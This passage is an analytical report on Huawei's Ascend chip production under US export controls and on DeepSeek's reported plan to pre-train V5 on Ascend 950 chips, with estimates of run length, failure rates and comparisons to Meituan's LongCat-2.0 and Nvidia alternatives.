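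Huawei also competes with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba for CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of it will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. As long as HBM supply limits chip production, each stack that goes to a rival leaves one fewer for Ascend, and the total number of chips stays about the same.

### What the export controls have achieved

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's small output. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, over three times Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascend chips that year. Beijing's request in the 2025 trade talks covered the limits on HBM but not those on lithography tools, which suggests memory was the more urgent problem.

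Epoch AI expects the effect to last. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach 11% of Nvidia's output. As Chinese memory production grows, SMIC's older manufacturing technology should limit Huawei more than memory does. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing speed per gigabyte grows from 2.7 to 9 times.

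Even so, the controls failed to stop large shipments to China. Samsung sent about 7 million stacks of HBM there in the month between the announcement of the memory controls and their enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei also obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 depended on these purchases, which makes it a poor measure of what China can make alone.

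Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won otherwise. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called DeepSeek's shift to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web. Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to rewrite its kernels for Ascend or let Huawei's engineers work in its offices. Epoch AI thinks developers' feedback and better chips could reinforce each other, but that this process is at an early stage, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

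Supporters and critics of the export controls are partly arguing about different rules, with supporters focused on the limits on memory and manufacturing tools and critics on the limits on Nvidia's sales. Extra demand does little to raise Huawei's output in 2027 because the company already has more orders than it can fill, although higher prices help pay for new factories. Huawei should benefit more from what it learns from DeepSeek towards 2030, when it may have enough memory to make far more chips using that knowledge. The US government could in principle keep the limits on memory and tools while letting Nvidia sell more, and its policy on the H200 is a step in that direction.

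Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed them, so Huawei would probably have gained some of these customers without the export controls, which weakens the critics' case. It is impossible to say how many, because Beijing might not have risked turning Nvidia away without a Chinese alternative, and the controls sped up the search for one.

If Huawei's output falls or stagnates in 2027 once its foreign memory is gone, and Chinese developers delay models for lack of chips, that would support the view that the export controls work. If engineers take apart a 960DT and find Chinese HBM, and Huawei ships such chips by the million, the limits on memory will have failed sooner than Epoch AI expects. If companies that can freely buy H200s keep ordering Ascend chips for training without pressure from Beijing, that would be the best evidence that Huawei could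 keep the customers it gained through the controls even if the controls ended.

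## The plan to train DeepSeek-V5 on Ascend in 2027

DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Chinese news reports from November 2026 that rely on unnamed sources. The plan is much more ambitious than anything DeepSeek is known to have done on Ascend. Its 2025 attempt to train on Ascend reportedly failed, and the Shenzhen team's training of V4 on the 910C was only a short stretch of post-training.

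### What the reports contain

On 3 November STAR Market Daily cited several people in the supply chain who said that DeepSeek planned to use Ascend for V5's pre-training, but it gave no chip model or date. 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 will be V5's core training hardware, in 2027. This two-sentence item credits the Chinese outlet Caiwen and carries a notice that AI generated its text. Li reported the same chip and year a day later, possibly from the same source. The chip and the year are therefore less certain than the choice of Ascend.

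The chip would presumably be the 950DT, the version Huawei made for training. That fits the October report, relayed by EconoTimes, that DeepSeek intended to start training on it before the end of the year. The word "core" also allows for other hardware, such as the 960DT.

金融界 reports that DeepSeek used Ascend only for inference with V4, while Cunningham mentions a Reuters report that DeepSeek used it for some of the training. Both accounts could describe the same work, because much of post-training consists of generating answers, which is inference.

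### Deliveries by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that V5's pre-training has begun, but some 950DTs have reached DeepSeek. On 1 December, DeepSeek announced that machines with 128 of these chips each were already serving large numbers of V4.1 Flash users. It did not mention training or give the number of machines. A training run on 10,000 chips would need 79 machines.

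The 950DT seems to have arrived somewhat later than Huawei hoped. In June a Huawei Cloud executive said the company would install the chip in its cloud in August, and observers expected DeepSeek to be among the first users, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). In September Huawei was still testing 950DT systems. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built from the chip began operating in mid-November, for foreign customers. The whole project cost about $150 million. That would buy at most 7,500 chips at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, and fewer after the cost of buildings and networking.

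### What pre-training demands

Huawei can set up inference quickly. According to a book by Zhejiang University professor Fang Xingdong, cited in STAR Market Daily, Huawei and DeepSeek installed and tested more than 3,000 Ascend chips for V3 and R1 in about three days over the Lunar New Year of 2025. Those chips could work in many small groups, each serving its own users. In pre-training, however, all the chips work on the same model, and each step depends on the one before.

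Suppose 10,000 chips train a model on 33 trillion tokens in 38 days. If they process 60 million tokens per step, the run has 550,000 steps of about six seconds each. In every step, each chip processes its share of the text and calculates gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change. The chips then combine their gradients and update the parameters. None can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so if one chip takes 6.6 seconds per step instead of six, the whole run takes 10% longer.

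The amount of data the chips exchange depends on how DeepSeek divides the model. Suppose V5 has 1.6 trillion parameters, like V4-Pro, and DeepSeek trains 20 copies on different text, with each copy spread over 500 chips. Each chip then holds 3.2 billion parameters and 6.4 gigabytes of gradients, at two bytes per parameter. To average these gradients with the matching chips in the other 19 copies, each chip has to send about 12 gigabytes per step. At 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of the network cards DeepSeek used for V3, this takes a quarter of a second, or 4% of the step. Software can do some of this transfer during the calculations. But chips within each copy also exchange tokens and partial results in every layer, and those transfers are harder to overlap with the calculations.

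Intel researchers have shown that mixture-of-experts training can scale well without Nvidia's chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 220 billion parameters on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel processors. When they increased the number of processors 32-fold, from 384 to 12,288, training ran about 29 times as fast. They used only 100 billion tokens, 0.3% as many as V4-Pro was trained on, so the test measured the cluster's speed but was too short to show whether it could keep running for weeks.

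Rounding errors also matter more in training than in inference, where an error affects one answer. In pre-training, an error changes the parameters that all later steps build on. Suppose a parameter is 1 and each step should add 0.001. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so the chip rounds 1.001 back to 1. After 1,000 steps the parameter should be 2, but it is still 1. Training software therefore keeps a more precise copy of every parameter, which is one reason training takes so much memory.

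Even with such precautions, the loss can suddenly jump, as it did repeatedly when DeepSeek pre-trained V4. On a new chip, engineers have to find out whether the model's design, a badly written kernel or a faulty processor caused the jump. This is easier if the software always calculates in the same order, because engineers can then repeat a step and know that the hardware is at fault if the result differs.

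Chips also fail outright. If each chip stops the run once every two years, as in the earlier example of 2,048 chips, a run on 10,000 chips stops about every 105 minutes. Suppose the software saves a copy of the model every 15 minutes, each save takes one minute, and restarting takes 15. An average cycle then lasts 120 minutes, including the restart. The cluster spends seven of those minutes saving, 15 restarting, and 7.5 on work that is lost because it wasn't saved, so it makes progress about 75% of the time. If each chip instead stops the run every six months, there is a failure every 26 minutes, and the share falls to 41%.

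These results are close to the 40% to 75% range that Cunningham assumes for large Ascend clusters. Huawei has reported cutting daily training failures by 70%, but Cunningham points out that it did not give the original number. The cluster could shorten each interruption by saving its progress more often, which takes up bandwidth, or by keeping spare chips ready, which leaves them idle.

### How long a V5 run might take

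Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large V5 will be. For an illustrative estimate, suppose it uses 50 billion parameters per token and learns from 33 trillion tokens, almost the same as V4-Pro. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training takes

6 × 50 billion × 33 trillion = 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

A 950DT can in theory perform 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second, or one petaflop. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish in 3.3 million seconds, or 38 days. The next table shows how lower utilisation and the failures described above would change this.

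| Case | Utilisation | Time spent making progress | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 30% | 100% | 38 days |
| Half the utilisation | 15% | 100% | 76 days |
| A failure every 105 minutes | 30% | 75% | 51 days |
| A failure every 26 minutes | 30% | 41% | 93 days |
| Half the utilisation and a failure every 26 minutes | 15% | 41% | 186 days |

The first row is optimistic even without counting failures. The 950DTs Huawei lists for sale reach only 0.8 to 0.92 petaflops, which adds three to ten days. If FP8 proved unstable on the new chip and DeepSeek had to train in a 16-bit format, the run would take about twice as long. Utilisation of 30% is realistic with well-tuned software, since the Shenzhen team reached 34% with V4-Pro on the 910C.

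Cunningham is more pessimistic. His central estimate for 50,000 950DTs implies that 10,000 would take about 101 days to complete this run, with a range of roughly 70 to 300 days. The central rate per chip is about that of a 950DT running 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, with a quarter of the time lost.

V5 could also be larger than V4-Pro. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion parameters per token. If V5 used that many, the 38-day run would take 79 days. The 960DT's doubled computing speed would help, but its interconnect is hardly any faster, so the chips might spend more of their time waiting for data.

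DeepSeek also has to test designs and data on smaller models before the main run and do post-training afterwards. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of all the computing used to develop a model. On that basis, even the 38-day case would need the equivalent of the whole cluster for more than six months. DeepSeek could do some of this work on Nvidia's chips or on Ascend chips that it otherwise uses for inference, since small experiments don't need 10,000 chips at once.

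### Large models already trained on Chinese chips

Huawei trained large models on Ascend well before the 950. In May 2025 it published a paper on Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. Cunningham cites Huawei's figure of 30% utilisation for a tuned Pangu Ultra run on about 6,000 Ascend processors. The figure shows that Huawei's own engineers could make such training reasonably efficient. It is weaker evidence of how other developers would fare, because Huawei could fit the model to its chips and had an incentive to present them well.

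The best evidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that also develops AI models. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a model it had trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model so far to complete full training on Chinese-made chips.

LongCat-2.0 is almost the same size as V4-Pro. According to Meituan's documentation, *LongCat-2.0*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. That comes to about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than in the illustrative V5 run, so Meituan has already done a job of this size. STAR Market Daily wrote that V5 could be the first to show whether a top Chinese model can be pre-trained on Chinese chips, which is true only if LongCat-2.0 doesn't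 count as a top model.

Meituan has not named the chip, but it was very likely Ascend. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that the training used Huawei's communication library. According to xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, outsiders inferred that the chip was the Ascend 910C from clues such as the network speed and 64 GB of memory per die, but neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed this.

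Cunningham rules out the 910C because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800, while a 910C has 128 GB. He thinks the older 910B, with 64 GB, is more likely. But each of the 910C's two dies has 64 GB, and Meituan may have counted each die as an accelerator, as the Shenzhen team did. Meituan also grouped its chips into supernodes of up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which uses the 910C, has 48 servers. If Meituan did use the 910C, its 50,000 accelerators may be 25,000 complete chips.

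The result would be encouraging for DeepSeek whichever chip Meituan used, since both are older than the 950 and lack FP8. Meituan had to work around the chips' limits. It divided the work among them in six ways, and reports that its supernode layout raised training throughput by about 30%. It also gave the model a table of 135 billion parameters for common sequences of tokens, where lookups need little arithmetic.

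Meituan reports that the run had no rollbacks and no unrecoverable jumps in the loss. Some hardware almost certainly failed, since even if each of 50,000 processors stopped the run only once every two years, there would be a failure about every 21 minutes. "No rollbacks" probably means that engineers never had to discard healthy training steps and return to an older copy of the model because it had learned something harmful. Meituan used calculations that give the same result every time and checks for random memory errors, which would help to prevent such rollbacks.

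Meituan has not published the run's exact length, its utilisation or the time it lost to failures. Cunningham estimates 33 days, assuming 30% utilisation. Meituan's phrase "millions of accelerator-days" suggests at least 40 days. DeepSeek may have far fewer chips, which would make it harder than it was for Meituan to compensate for poor efficiency by using more of them.

LongCat-2.0 compares less well with other models in independent tests than in Meituan's own. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, Meituan measured a score of 59.5%, compared with the 58.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 and the 69.2% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.8. According to Cunningham, third-party benchmarks place the model near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the leading models of the time. The chips are probably not the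 main reason, because a model trained with the same data and methods should be about equally good on any hardware that calculates correctly. DeepSeek also has more experience than Meituan in building leading models.

A more recent example shows that smaller teams can also move their training code to Ascend. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that reads and generates images, which its developers trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend. They used a Huawei tool that redirects CUDA commands to Ascend, so they did not have to rewrite every reference to CUDA in the model's code, but they had to rebuild the part that runs the experts because it used a kernel written for GPUs. Memory per chip was the main limit on training, as it was for Meituan. The 950DT might not ease this much, since the version in Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets has only 96 GB.

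### Nvidia chips as a fallback

DeepSeek switched to Nvidia's chips when its Ascend run failed in 2025. According to EconoTimes, it is still looking for ways to get Nvidia's advanced chips, so it may want to be able to switch again for V5.

In November 2026, The Information's *Alice Huang's Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips* reported on another possible route. Three people with direct knowledge told the publication that a network of companies had recently invested in DeepSeek. According to the headline, the companies promised Nvidia chips, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek received any. The article's public keywords include Blackwell, a line of chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

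Even a small delivery of B300s could matter, because 1,000 to 1,250 of them could replace the 10,000 Ascend 950DTs in the illustrative run, at Cunningham's training ratio of eight to ten 950DTs per B300. DeepSeek could also try to buy H200s legally, if both Washington and Beijing approve. About 5,000 H200s would match the 10,000 950DTs in theoretical computing speed. Renting Nvidia chips abroad became harder in November, when the new US rule on remote access took effect.

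Chu reports that the inference program DeepSeek released in December supports both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950. A fallback for training would require two sets of kernels that also cover the backward pass.

With both sets in place, DeepSeek could even switch to Nvidia's chips during the run. A saved copy of the model is a collection of numbers that either kind of chip can load. Engineers would first have to divide it differently among the new chips and check that the loss continued to fall as before. Small differences in rounding would be harmless, but a mismatch between two kernels could undo weeks of training. Training a small model on both kinds of chip beforehand and comparing the results would be a cheaper way to find such a mismatch.
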